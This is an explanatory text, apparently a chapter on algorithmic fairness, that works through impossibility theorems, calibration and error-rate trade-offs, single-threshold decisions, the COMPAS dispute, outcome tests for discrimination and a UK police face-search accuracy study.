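If the groups have the same base rate, a score can meet all the conditions at once. Giving everyone the base rate as their score does this, but such a score is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people. Whether a more informative score can also meet the conditions depends on the data.

In a medical example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a higher share of women than men carry a disease. Any test that estimates a person's risk of being a carrier must then systematically overestimate or underestimate the risk for at least one sex, give carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other, or give healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy people of the other. Calibration also rules out equal average scores for groups with different base rates, because the average score in a calibrated group equals its base rate.

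### A calibrated score with equal error rates

Under this theorem, a calibrated score can still produce decisions with equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) apply calibration to the score and equalised odds to the decisions made by using the same cutoff for everyone. They prove that decisions can come from a calibrated score with cutoff c exactly when every group's positive predictive value (PPV) is at least c and every group's false omission rate (FOR) is below c.

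If decisions come from applying a cutoff to a calibrated score, each group's PPV is above the cutoff and its FOR is below it, because the PPV is the average score of the people above the cutoff and the FOR is the average score of the people below it. Conversely, if each group's PPV and FOR meet these two limits, we can give everyone selected their group's PPV as a new score and everyone rejected their group's FOR. The new score is calibrated, and the cutoff falls between its two values, so it produces the same decisions. We then need to find an operating point that both groups can reach and that satisfies the two limits in each.

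Group H already has a false positive rate of 0.176 and a true positive rate of 0.5625. This point lies below G's ROC curve, so the course can give G the same rates with a lottery. Each group's new scores are its positive predictive value and its false omission rate, which are 0.76 and 0.35 in G and 0.60 and 0.20 in H. A cutoff of 0.5 then gives both groups the same error rates.

This two-valued score reduces the number of finishers admitted from G from 420 to 281 and widens the gap between the groups' PPVs. Nobody in G now has the same score as anybody in H, so the assurance that a given score means the same thing in both groups never applies. Reich and Vijaykumar then search for the most accurate score that meets both conditions, which can keep more detail than the two-valued one. Applied to COMPAS, their method removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

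The four scores above give equal error rates at any cutoff from just over 0.35 to 0.60, but no calibrated score based on the course's data would do so at a cutoff of 0.33. More informative data raises the ROC curves and widens the range of cutoffs at which a calibrated score can give equal error rates.

### Allowing small gaps

Few institutions need exact equality, and in a finite sample they would rarely find it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem. If their three conditions hold to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where:

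f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

The value of f is about 0.105 for a tolerance of 1 per cent and 0.32 for 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the theorem therefore rules nothing out for groups like G and H, whose base rates differ by 18 percentage points.

Matsui Smola and Smola derive a tighter limit. If a calibrated score's average in each outcome class differs between the groups by at most t, then the average distance between score and outcome (counted as 1 or 0) is at most t/|p0 − p1| in each group. For t = 0.05, the average distance in G and H would have to be 0.28 or less. It is 0.36 for the present score, so the course would need better predictions to reduce the gaps to 0.05.

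They also show how well a classifier can still predict when statistical parity and equalised odds hold only roughly. In each group, TPR − FPR can be no larger than the sum of the selection-rate gap and the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, divided by the base-rate gap. In the mortgage example, the bank could have an FPR of 0.275 and a TPR of 0.675 for experienced applicants, and 0.325 and 0.725 for younger ones. The selection rates would be 0.41 and 0.37. The selection-rate, TPR and FPR gaps are all within five percentage points, and the TPR in each group is still 40 points above the FPR, as it was at point B.

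*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) examines what happens when the FPR, FNR and PPV may differ between groups by a set tolerance. Bell, Bynum and colleagues round every rate to a whole percentage and count the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's formula in both groups. They find 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remain for base rates that differ by up to about 20 points.

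Two groups with base rates of 0.40 and 0.50 can have more combinations of true positive rates, false positive rates and posterior probabilities than two groups with base rates of 0.10 and 0.20. This is probably because the formula depends on the odds, which differ by a factor of 1.5 in the first case and 2.25 in the second.

If accuracy replaces the PPV, the feasible share of all pairs of FPR and FNR is exactly 4γ/d − 4γ²/d², where γ is the tolerance and d is the base-rate gap, which must be at least 2γ. The share is 75 per cent when γ is 0.05 and d is 0.20. This makes the situation look better than it is, because half of all possible pairs belong to classifiers no better than chance.

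Bell and colleagues also used an optimiser on five real datasets. It had to select a fixed number of people from each, at most 70 per cent of them with the outcome, while keeping the gaps between groups small. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, with base rates of 40 per cent in rural areas and 28 per cent in cities, it succeeded when selecting 5 to 90 per cent of the sample. For the German exam, with base rates of 27 and 9 per cent, it found no such selection. Grouping people by both race and sex makes the task harder, because the largest base-rate gap among the smaller groups is at least as big as the gap between the larger ones.

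The optimiser had access to everyone's true outcome, so a successful run proves only that a suitable list of people exists. A model might not be able to find that list from the data available when the decision is due.

The three measures tend to be easier to bring close together when few people are selected. Suppose the course admits only people with a score of 0.8, taking all 100 in H and drawing 156 of the 400 in G by lottery. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.25 and a PPV of 0.80, and the FPRs, 0.063 in G and 0.029 in H, are within five percentage points of each other. But the course now rejects three-quarters of the people who would finish, and G's FPR is still 2.1 times H's. A tolerance in percentage points is easy to meet when the rates are small, so anyone setting one should also look at the ratio.

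### An accounting identity for the remaining gaps

If some gaps must remain, accuracy determines their combined size. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome they prove:

miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × (G's share of people with the outcome − G's share of people without it)

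Miscalibration is the difference between the groups in how often people with a given score have the outcome, added up over all scores as a weighted sum. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores within each outcome class, also added up as a weighted sum. The weights are largest where there are many people and both groups are well represented. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between score and outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget".

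The proof uses covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Let A be 1 for members of G and 0 for members of H, and let S be the score.

1. Comparing people with the same score splits the covariance of Y and A into the miscalibration plus the covariance of S and A.
2. Comparing people with the same outcome splits the covariance of S and A into the imbalance plus whatever comes from the average scores y and x of the two outcome classes.
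3. Miscalibration and imbalance therefore add up to p(1 − p)(1 − y + x) times the difference in G's shares, with p, y and x now taken over the whole population. For a calibrated score, p(1 − p)(1 − y + x) is the MSE.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows when miscalibration and imbalance are both zero, because then either the MSE is zero or G makes up the same share of both outcome classes, which means the base rates are equal.

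For yes-or-no decisions, we use the pooled positive predictive value (PPV) as the score of everyone selected and the pooled false omission rate (FOR) as the score of everyone rejected. With the course's threshold at 0.5, the PPV is 0.667, the FOR is 0.20 and the mean squared error (MSE) is 0.188. G accounts for 61.0 per cent of the finishers and 42.4 per cent of the non-finishers, a difference of 0.186 as a proportion, so the budget is 0.188 × 0.186, or 0.03497.

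| Rate | Gap, G minus H | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.100 | 0.1000 | 0.01000 |
| FOR | 0 | 0.1273 | 0 |
| TPR | 0.2775 | 0.0455 | 0.01263 |
| FPR | 0.1835 | 0.0672 | 0.01234 |
| Total | | | 0.03497 |

A change that does not affect the MSE can only move amounts between the rows, while a more accurate classifier reduces their total. In experiments on COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin added a growing penalty on imbalance during training. Imbalance fell, miscalibration rose, and the total increased because the model became less accurate. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in this setting.

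The total is a net figure, so a gap in favour of G cancels one in favour of H, and the individual gaps can be much larger than the total. An institution that cares mainly about one gap, such as the gap in TPR, may reasonably accept a larger total to close it. The link to accuracy depends on the outcome having only two values. For an outcome on a continuous scale, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect score that has no miscalibration and no imbalance even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

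### Lists of criteria

Matsui Smola and Smola consider criteria that compare two groups' averages of some function of people's data, as statistical parity does with the decision. They prove that if the distribution of the data differs between the groups, a model that satisfies any finite list of these criteria violates some other criterion of the same kind. Adding more measures to an audit therefore does not prove that the two groups get the same treatment.

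The proof represents each group's data as a vector, with different distributions getting different vectors. A criterion is satisfied when its direction is perpendicular to the difference between the two groups' vectors. That difference is not zero, so a criterion pointing along it fails. The argument extends to comparisons within an outcome class, such as error rates, and holds even when base rates are equal.

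Audits can still be useful despite this result, because the extra criterion may be a difference that nobody has reason to care about. Matsui Smola and Smola agree that its importance depends on the application. A finite list of criteria is also enough when the data take few values. The course's score has only three values, so equal selection rates at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 would prove that G and H have the same distribution of scores. On real data, a few well-chosen criteria can account for most of the difference between groups. In the COMPAS data, the best two criteria accounted for all but about 10 per cent of the squared distance between the groups' vectors, while in income data from California, reaching the same level took 30 criteria.

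### Which pairs are compatible

When base rates are equal, both measures in any of these pairs can be equal across groups, though a particular classifier may still not achieve this. The table gives the conditions for exact equality when base rates differ.

| Pair | Can both hold? |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | Yes. If the TPR is above the selection rate, the group with the lower base rate has the higher FPR. |
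| Statistical parity and equalised odds | Only if TPR = FPR, as in a lottery |
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | Yes, with TPRs in inverse proportion to the base rates |
| Statistical parity and sufficiency | No |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | Yes. Unless the PPV is 1, the FPRs are in the ratio of the base-rate odds. |
| Equalised odds and predictive parity | Only with no false positives or no true positives |
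| Equalised odds and sufficiency | Only if the decisions are all right or all wrong |
| Calibration and predictive parity at one threshold | Yes, if the average score above the threshold is the same in both groups |
| Calibration and equal average scores for whole groups | No |
| Calibration and equal average scores in each outcome class | Only with a perfect score |
| Calibration of the score and equalised odds at one cutoff | Yes, if both groups can reach an operating point where every PPV is at least the cutoff and every FOR is below it |

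## Using one threshold for every group

The course in the running example applies one threshold to both groups. If its scores are accurate and each kind of mistake does the same harm whoever it affects, no other rule does less harm on average. A single threshold usually leaves gaps between the groups in the selection rate, the TPR and the FPR, and the direction of those gaps is often predictable before anyone makes a decision.

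### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a false positive costs c_FP, a false negative costs c_FN and a correct decision costs nothing. For someone whose true probability of the positive outcome is s, selection has an expected cost of (1 − s)·c_FP and rejection has an expected cost of s·c_FN. Selection is cheaper when:

s > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a wasted place is as bad as turning away a finisher, the threshold is 0.5. If turning away a finisher is twice as bad, the threshold drops to 0.33. If a wasted place is twice as bad, it rises to 0.67 and only the top band gets in. The formula includes neither the person's group nor the group's base rate, because a calibrated score already reflects the base rate.

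Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues derive the same rule for pre-trial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They count the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtract a constant c for each person detained, so the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is above c. They also show that one threshold is best when the number of people detained is fixed in advance. If the course has exactly 500 places, for example, it should admit the 400 people from G and 100 from H who score 0.8. Of these, 400 would finish, which is more than among any other 500 people.

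The argument assumes that c is the same for everyone. If one defendant would lose a job over a month in jail and another would lose nothing, minimising cost means using different thresholds for them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow for this in principle but think these differences are hard to estimate. Their measure also leaves out any long-term effects of detention on defendants or their neighbourhoods.

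With equal costs, minimising cost means minimising the number of errors. The course has these options for its 2,000 applicants:

| Who gets in | False positives | False negatives | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 820 | 820 |
| Scores of 0.8 | 100 | 420 | 520 |
| Scores of 0.5 and 0.8 | 300 | 220 | 520 |
| Everyone | 1,180 | 0 | 1,180 |

The two middle rows tie because half of the 400 people in the middle band would finish, so the course makes 200 errors about them whether it admits them all or rejects them all. No rule based on these scores can be expected to make fewer than 520 errors, even with a separate threshold for each group. At a threshold of 0.5, each group accounts for 260 of the errors, but most of G's are false positives and most of H's are false negatives.

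The ROC plane gives the same answer by another route. The expected cost per applicant is p·(1 − TPR)·c_FN + (1 − p)·FPR·c_FP, so points of equal cost lie on a line with this slope:

(1 − p)/p · c_FP/c_FN

Lines nearer the top left corner have lower expected loss, and the best operating point is where the ROC curve touches the lowest-loss line it can reach. At a score of s, the ROC curve of a calibrated score has a slope of s/(1 − s) · (1 − p)/p. Setting this equal to the slope of the lines cancels the base rate and leaves s/(1 − s) = c_FP/c_FN, which is the threshold rule written in odds.

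With equal costs, the line has a slope of 1 for G and 2.125 for H. The two curves have these same slopes along the middle band, so one threshold puts the groups at different operating points.

### Which group gets the higher rates

Camp (2025) proves in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* that gaps like these follow from two conditions. The first is calibration within groups, with the outcome becoming more common as the score rises, though the scores need not be probabilities. The second is the monotone likelihood ratio property, a condition on the two groups' score distributions.

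The second condition requires one group's members to become steadily more common relative to the other's as the score rises. G and H meet it, since G supplies 36 per cent of the applicants who score 0.2, 50 per cent of those who score 0.5 and 80 per cent of those who score 0.8. Two groups whose scores follow bell curves with the same spread but different averages also meet it. The condition fails when one group has more than its share of people at both ends of the scale, which can happen when the model has better information about that group.

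When both conditions hold, the group with the higher base rate comes out as follows at any threshold that selects some people and rejects others:

| Rate | Group with the higher base rate | G and H at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | higher | 0.60 and 0.30 |
| TPR | higher | 0.84 and 0.5625 |
| FPR | higher | 0.36 and 0.176 |
| PPV | higher or equal | 0.70 and 0.60 |
| FOR | higher or equal | 0.20 and 0.20 |

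The FOR is equal in the example because everyone below the threshold has the same score. The earlier incompatibility results show only that certain measures cannot all be equal. Camp's result is stronger for the groups it covers, because it shows that the selection rate, the TPR and the FPR must each differ between them, and in which direction.

When the ratio of G to H rises with the score, G's scores are shifted upwards compared with H's, so a larger share of G is above any threshold. People with the same score are equally likely to finish in either group, so the ratio of G to H also rises with the score among finishers, and G has the higher TPR. The same is true among non-finishers, so G also has the higher FPR. Among the people above the threshold, G's scores are again shifted upwards, so its PPV is at least as high as H's.

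Camp also gives minimum sizes for the gaps, as ratios. Let G stand for the group with the higher base rate. At least one of these must be true:

- H's FNR divided by G's is at least p_G/p_H.
- G's FPR divided by H's is at least (1 − p_H)/(1 − p_G).

For the course, the two minimums are 1.56 and 1.36. The actual ratios are 2.73 and 2.04, so both statements are true. The same minimums apply to selection. Either G's selection rate is at least 1.56 times H's, or H's rejection rate is at least 1.36 times G's.

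At least one of the first pair of statements must hold if G becomes relatively more common as the score rises. The FNR statement fails only if the course misses more finishers per applicant in G than in H, which requires some score below the threshold to be more common in G than in H. The FPR statement fails only if G has fewer false positives per applicant than H, which requires some score above the threshold to be more common in H than in G. The two statements cannot both fail, because G would then be relatively more common at the lower score than at the higher one.

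The guarantee can be weak when the outcome is rare. With base rates of 2 and 1 per cent, FPRs of 10.11 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second are enough to satisfy it.

### ProPublica and COMPAS

The error rates in the COMPAS dispute come from applying a single threshold to everyone. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial, because the county uses the score mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. It then matched scores to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

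Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. An arrest is an imperfect measure of crime, but both sides of the dispute relied on it. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high as positive decisions because the company's guide for practitioners indicated that supervising agencies would take more interest in them. The journalists calculated the error rates using 7,214 people with at least two years of records.

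| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| FOR | 35.0% | 28.8% |

Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as black defendants to have a low label, so the FNR gap is in the opposite direction to the FPR gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as positive, the FPRs fell to 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. The difference between them halved in percentage points, but their ratio grew from about two to about three.

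ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, and found that black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. This adds less than it seems to, because COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, and defendants who match on the few in the regression can still differ on the rest.

Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, replied with a technical report. In its summary, *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the journalists' statistics ignored the different base rates. It preferred predictive parity, which roughly holds in the table. Among defendants labelled medium or high risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. The rates were also similar at individual scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that among defendants with a score of 7, 61 per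 cent of black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

Downey (2018), in a notebook that reproduces ProPublica's tables, calculated the error rates that would follow if COMPAS met Northpointe's standard exactly, with every group having the PPV and FOR of the whole sample. For the two base rates in the table, the FPRs would be about 53 per cent for black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants, and the FNRs about 20 and 58 per cent respectively. The real gaps are smaller because the real predictive values are unequal. Moving COMPAS closer to Northpointe's standard would therefore have widened the gaps in error rates that ProPublica considered unfair.

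Camp's theorem explains why ProPublica would have found gaps in the same direction whichever threshold it had used. Camp confirms that COMPAS is approximately calibrated for the two groups and that the ratio of their score distributions rises with the score. By the counts in Downey's notebook, a score of 1 is 0.39 times as common among black defendants as among white defendants. This ratio rises at every step, passes 1 at a score of 5 and reaches 2.97 at a score of 10.

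Camp then compares the gaps with their guaranteed minimums at every possible threshold. The base rates require either that black defendants be selected at 1.31 times the rate of white defendants, or that white defendants be rejected at 1.25 times the rate of black defendants. Downey's counts give these ratios at four of the thresholds:

| Lowest score selected | Selected, black | Selected, white | Selection ratio | Rejection ratio |
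|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.2% | 72.2% | 1.24 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 58.8% | 34.8% | 1.69 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 27.7% | 11.2% | 2.47 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 2.6% | 2.97 | 1.06 |

At ProPublica's threshold of 5, the ratios of both error rates exceed their minimums. The FNR ratio is 1.71 against a minimum of 1.31, and the FPR ratio is 1.91 against a minimum of 1.25. At the extreme thresholds, only one ratio in each row reaches its minimum, which is all the theorem guarantees.

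None of this shows whether the scores deserve trust. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the two-year reoffending files that ProPublica built and many researchers have reused. The figures above are the ones both sides argued over, but they may not be accurate for Broward County.

### What it would cost to close the gap

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the same source to estimate how much public safety a court would give up by equalising error rates. They predicted whether each of 3,377 black and white defendants would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Because COMPAS scores are coarse and the company did not design them for Broward County, they trained their own model, without race as an input. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS.

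Each rule they tested detains 30 per cent of defendants, about the share with a medium or high COMPAS score for violence. With one threshold, the court detains 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, it detains 32 and 14 per cent. The researchers then found the safest rule that would remove each kind of gap:

| What must be equal | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
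|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17% | 9% |
| FPR | 14% | 7% |
| Selection rate among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" defendants here are those the court would release under the single threshold. The court detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants, so equalising the FPR means jailing about 42 lower-risk people and releasing the same number of higher-risk people instead. The 7 per cent increase is relative to the violent crime that released defendants would commit under the single threshold, so 100 crimes would become 107.

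These losses are real but modest, and they would change with a more accurate model, a different detention rate or a different outcome. The estimates also hold the number of detainees fixed, which excludes other ways of spending money on safety. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention social services for released defendants, and supervision in place of jail.

When a classifier allocates help instead of punishment, closing a gap in FNRs can hurt the people in greatest need. Camp describes a screening programme for people at the highest risk of a disease. If the threshold is low enough, the lower-risk group has the higher FNR, even though everyone at the same risk gets the same offer. Equalising the FNRs would shift screening towards the lower-risk group, and the higher-risk group would lose the most relative to its need.

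### People far from the threshold

Whether the course admits someone depends only on her own score, but her group's false positive rate and true positive rate also depend on how many people in the group have scores far from the threshold.

Suppose an advertisement brings in 650 more applicants from G, all with a score of 0.2. Of these, 130 would finish the course and 520 would not. The course rejects them all and treats everyone else as before. G's FPR falls from 0.36 (180/500) to 0.176 (180/1,020), the same as H's. Its TPR falls from 0.84 to 0.67, closer to H's. No applicant from H has gained anything, but anyone monitoring the error rates would conclude that the course had become fairer to H.

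Camp makes the same argument about policing. If the police in a county otherwise like Broward arrested black residents far more often for minor offences, the black defendants would include many more low-risk people, and the FPR gap would shrink or disappear. The score would look better because the police treated black residents worse. In ProPublica's data, adding about 1,640 black defendants with low scores and no later arrest would have lowered the FPR for black defendants to the white figure of 23.5 per cent.

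How a decision-maker treats people at the threshold, the marginal cases, reveals the standard being applied. The FPR, the TPR and the PPV are averages over people on one or both sides of the threshold, so they can differ between groups held to the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that it can happen even when base rates are equal. They simulate two populations with the same average risk, one of which has more people at very high risk. A single threshold gives that population a higher detention rate and a higher FPR.

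### From a gap to discrimination, and back

One common definition of discrimination, from the economist Gary Becker, is a double standard in which a decision-maker requires a higher probability of success from one group than from another. This definition leaves out complaints about who suffers from the errors, but it is precise enough to test whether error rates reveal this kind of discrimination.

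A gap in error rates can arise without a double standard. G's FPR is 18 percentage points higher than H's, even though the course treats every score the same way in both groups.

Similar error rates don't show that every group faces the same threshold. Suppose the course keeps the threshold of 0.5 for H and raises it to 0.8 for G. G's operating point becomes (0.16, 0.64) and H's stays at (0.176, 0.5625), so the FPRs are less than two points apart. But the course rejects an applicant from G with a score of 0.5 and accepts an applicant from H with the same score. Camp describes a bank that demands much more of black borrowers than of white ones, so the black borrowers it accepts repay more often. A repayment model tested on the bank's outcomes could then have a higher FNR for white borrowers, which could be mistaken for evidence that the bank had wronged them rather than black borrowers.

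Decision-makers can still discriminate with calibrated scores and a single threshold. Suppose the organisers ignore everything about applicants from H except their group. All 1,000 would get a score of 0.32, which is perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 0.5 the course would admit none of them, and 180 future finishers would lose their places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a judge who wants to release every white defendant and uses a 30 per cent threshold for everyone. In both races, 20 per cent of defendants reoffend. The judge's model sorts black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent but gives every white defendant a risk of 20 per cent, so the judge jails some black defendants and no white ones.

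American lenders did something similar when they ignored signs of individual creditworthiness in order to refuse loans to racial minorities, a practice known as redlining. Ignoring relevant information makes decisions less accurate. In the course example, it raises the number of errors in H from 260 to 320. But an auditor needs the original data to find out what information the model left out, because the scores and outcomes alone don't show it.

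Camp concludes that where groups differ in risk, these error rates have very little power, if any, to measure unfairness. That is convincing for a gap in the expected direction, but a gap in the opposite direction is more informative. In the Swedish benefits model, women had no higher base rate of mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more than 1.5 times as often. Women could not have had the higher selection rate if the score had been calibrated, the threshold had been the same for both groups, and the score distributions had been of the kind Camp describes. At least one of those conditions must therefore have failed, and an investigator can check each of them.

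An auditor with access to an algorithm can read its threshold, which makes much of this guesswork unnecessary. Thresholds are harder to determine for people such as police officers and loan officers, who do not write theirs down.

### Comparing outcomes among people selected

Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares the success rate of decisions, or PPV, across groups. If black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may have been lending only to exceptionally good black applicants. A benchmark test instead compares selection rates, usually after adjusting for relevant differences between applicants.

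The outcome test also depends on people far from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, the course's PPV is 0.70 in G and 0.60 in H, so the test would wrongly suggest that applicants from G face a stricter standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example in which both tests are wrong. Police search red drivers if the chance of finding contraband is at least 30 per cent, but search blue drivers if it is at least 25 per cent, so they treat blue drivers worse. Because the police can more easily tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones, they search fewer blue drivers and find contraband in a larger share of those searches. Both tests therefore suggest that the police are biased against red drivers.

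*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) combines the two tests. Its robust outcome test indicates a stricter standard for a group only if the group has both a lower selection rate and a higher PPV. Gaebler and Goel prove that this result is always correct when the groups' risks have a monotone likelihood ratio, the condition in Camp's theorem.

In the proof, group A has a lower selection rate and a higher PPV than group B, and A's threshold is assumed to be no higher than B's.

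1. If A has the higher base rate, then at B's threshold it would have at least B's selection rate. Lowering A's threshold can only raise its selection rate, so it cannot be lower than B's.
2. If A has the lower base rate, then at B's threshold its PPV would be at most B's. Lowering A's threshold can only reduce its PPV, so it cannot be higher than B's.

Either way there is a contradiction, so A must face the higher threshold.

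The course shows what the test can and cannot detect:

| Thresholds | Selection rates, G and H | PPVs, G and H | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.60 | inconclusive |
| G 0.5, H 0.8 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.80 | stricter for H |
| G 0.8, H 0.5 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.60 | inconclusive |

In the last row, the test misses a large double standard against G because G's higher base rate keeps its selection rate above H's despite the stricter threshold. Gaebler and Goel acknowledge this weakness and find that it grows with the gap in base rates. An inconclusive result is therefore poor evidence that a decision-maker is fair.

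The condition on the risks is the other weak point. Gaebler and Goel checked it with estimated risks for online loans, COMPAS, police stops and the American bar exam, and it held approximately in all four. In simulations based on those data, the robust test almost never identified the wrong group, whereas the standard outcome test often did. But the robust test can fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other. In an example from Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint, a bank applies a 50 per cent threshold to everyone. It lends to 50 per cent of one group, of whom 62 per cent repay, and to 38 per cent of the other, of whom 67 per cent repay. The test would indicate a stricter standard for the second group, although the threshold is the same for both.

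Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 Californian police agencies made in 2022. Because a search is a burden, the test here indicates discrimination against a group when officers search its members more often but find contraband less often. It indicated discrimination against black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The standard outcome test implied that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to black people, which conflicts with most earlier research.

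The Californian records do not contain enough detail to estimate each person's risk, so Gaebler and Goel could not check the condition there. They rely instead on separate data on pedestrian stops, where it held approximately. If Californian officers find it much easier to tell who is carrying contraband in one racial group than in another, some of the 33 verdicts could be wrong. Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, because it is consistent across agencies, but a difference of that kind shared by all the agencies could explain it.

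## How one threshold produced different errors in police face searches

In the training course, a single threshold gives G and H different error rates because their base rates differ, even though a score of 0.5 means the same thing in both groups. Error rates can also differ between groups with the same base rate, if the same score is strong evidence about members of one group and weak evidence about members of the other. British police have used a score like this for years to search for suspects, and a government-commissioned test measured its errors on people whose identities the testers knew.

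### What a search does

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. Officers can search these photographs for a match to a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results.

The software, from the company Cognitec, scores each photograph in the database for similarity to the face in the picture. It then lists the highest-scoring photographs, leaving out any below a threshold. A trained operator compares the listed faces with the picture and passes any likely match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on the match. The similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

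Each search counts as one case. The outcome is positive if the person in the picture has a photograph in the database, and the decision is positive if the software lists somebody. A true positive is a search that lists the right person. A false positive is a search that lists somebody when the person in the picture is not in the database. With no threshold, the software would always list its best matches, however poor, so the FPR would be 100 per cent.

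### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes 401 subjects, most from agencies for actors and extras and some teenage police cadets. The Metropolitan Police had photographed them in 2022 in the style of custody pictures, on a phone and with an ordinary camera, and the subjects had also taken selfies.

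The testers put one custody-style picture of each subject into a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. They ran 3,513 searches with the subjects' other pictures, each of which should have found the right person. They also ran 3,914 searches with the subject's own photograph excluded from the database, so any match above the threshold was false. The TPR and the FPR come from separate sets of searches on the same people, so base rates cannot explain a gap in either rate.

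| Threshold | TPR: Asian | TPR: Black | TPR: white | FPR: Asian | FPR: Black | FPR: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

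At a threshold of 0.8, the software finds nearly everyone who is in the database, whatever their group. But when the person is not in the database, it lists a wrong person in about 55 of every 1,000 searches for Black faces, 40 of every 1,000 for Asian faces and fewer than 1 of every 1,000 for white faces.

The errors differ because the scores are distributed differently for Black and white subjects. When a Black subject is missing from the database, the most similar stranger scores above 0.7 in about half of searches, compared with about one search in nine for a white subject. True matches do not score correspondingly higher for Black subjects, and at the top of the scale they score lower. The database held about 30,000 photographs of each sex in each of the three ethnic groups, so Black subjects did not get more false matches because it contained more Black faces.

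The figure for Black subjects also combines two very different rates:

| Group | FPR at 0.8 | TPR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Black men have a lower FPR than Asian men or women, and almost all the false positives for Black subjects come from searches for women. The FPR also differs by age. At a threshold of 0.8, it is 5.2 per cent for subjects in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 or over.

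Some of these rates are based on very few errors. White subjects make up 168 of the 401, so their FPR of 0.04 per cent probably represents a single false match. The ratio between the Black and white rates is well over 100, but it could easily have been half or double that. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

### Moving the gap from one error to the other

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes every false positive in the test, so the groups no longer differ in FPR. They differ in TPR instead, because the software now misses 13 per cent of the Black subjects who are in the database, 9 per cent of the white subjects and 2 per cent of the Asian subjects. The laboratory found the differences between all three groups statistically significant.

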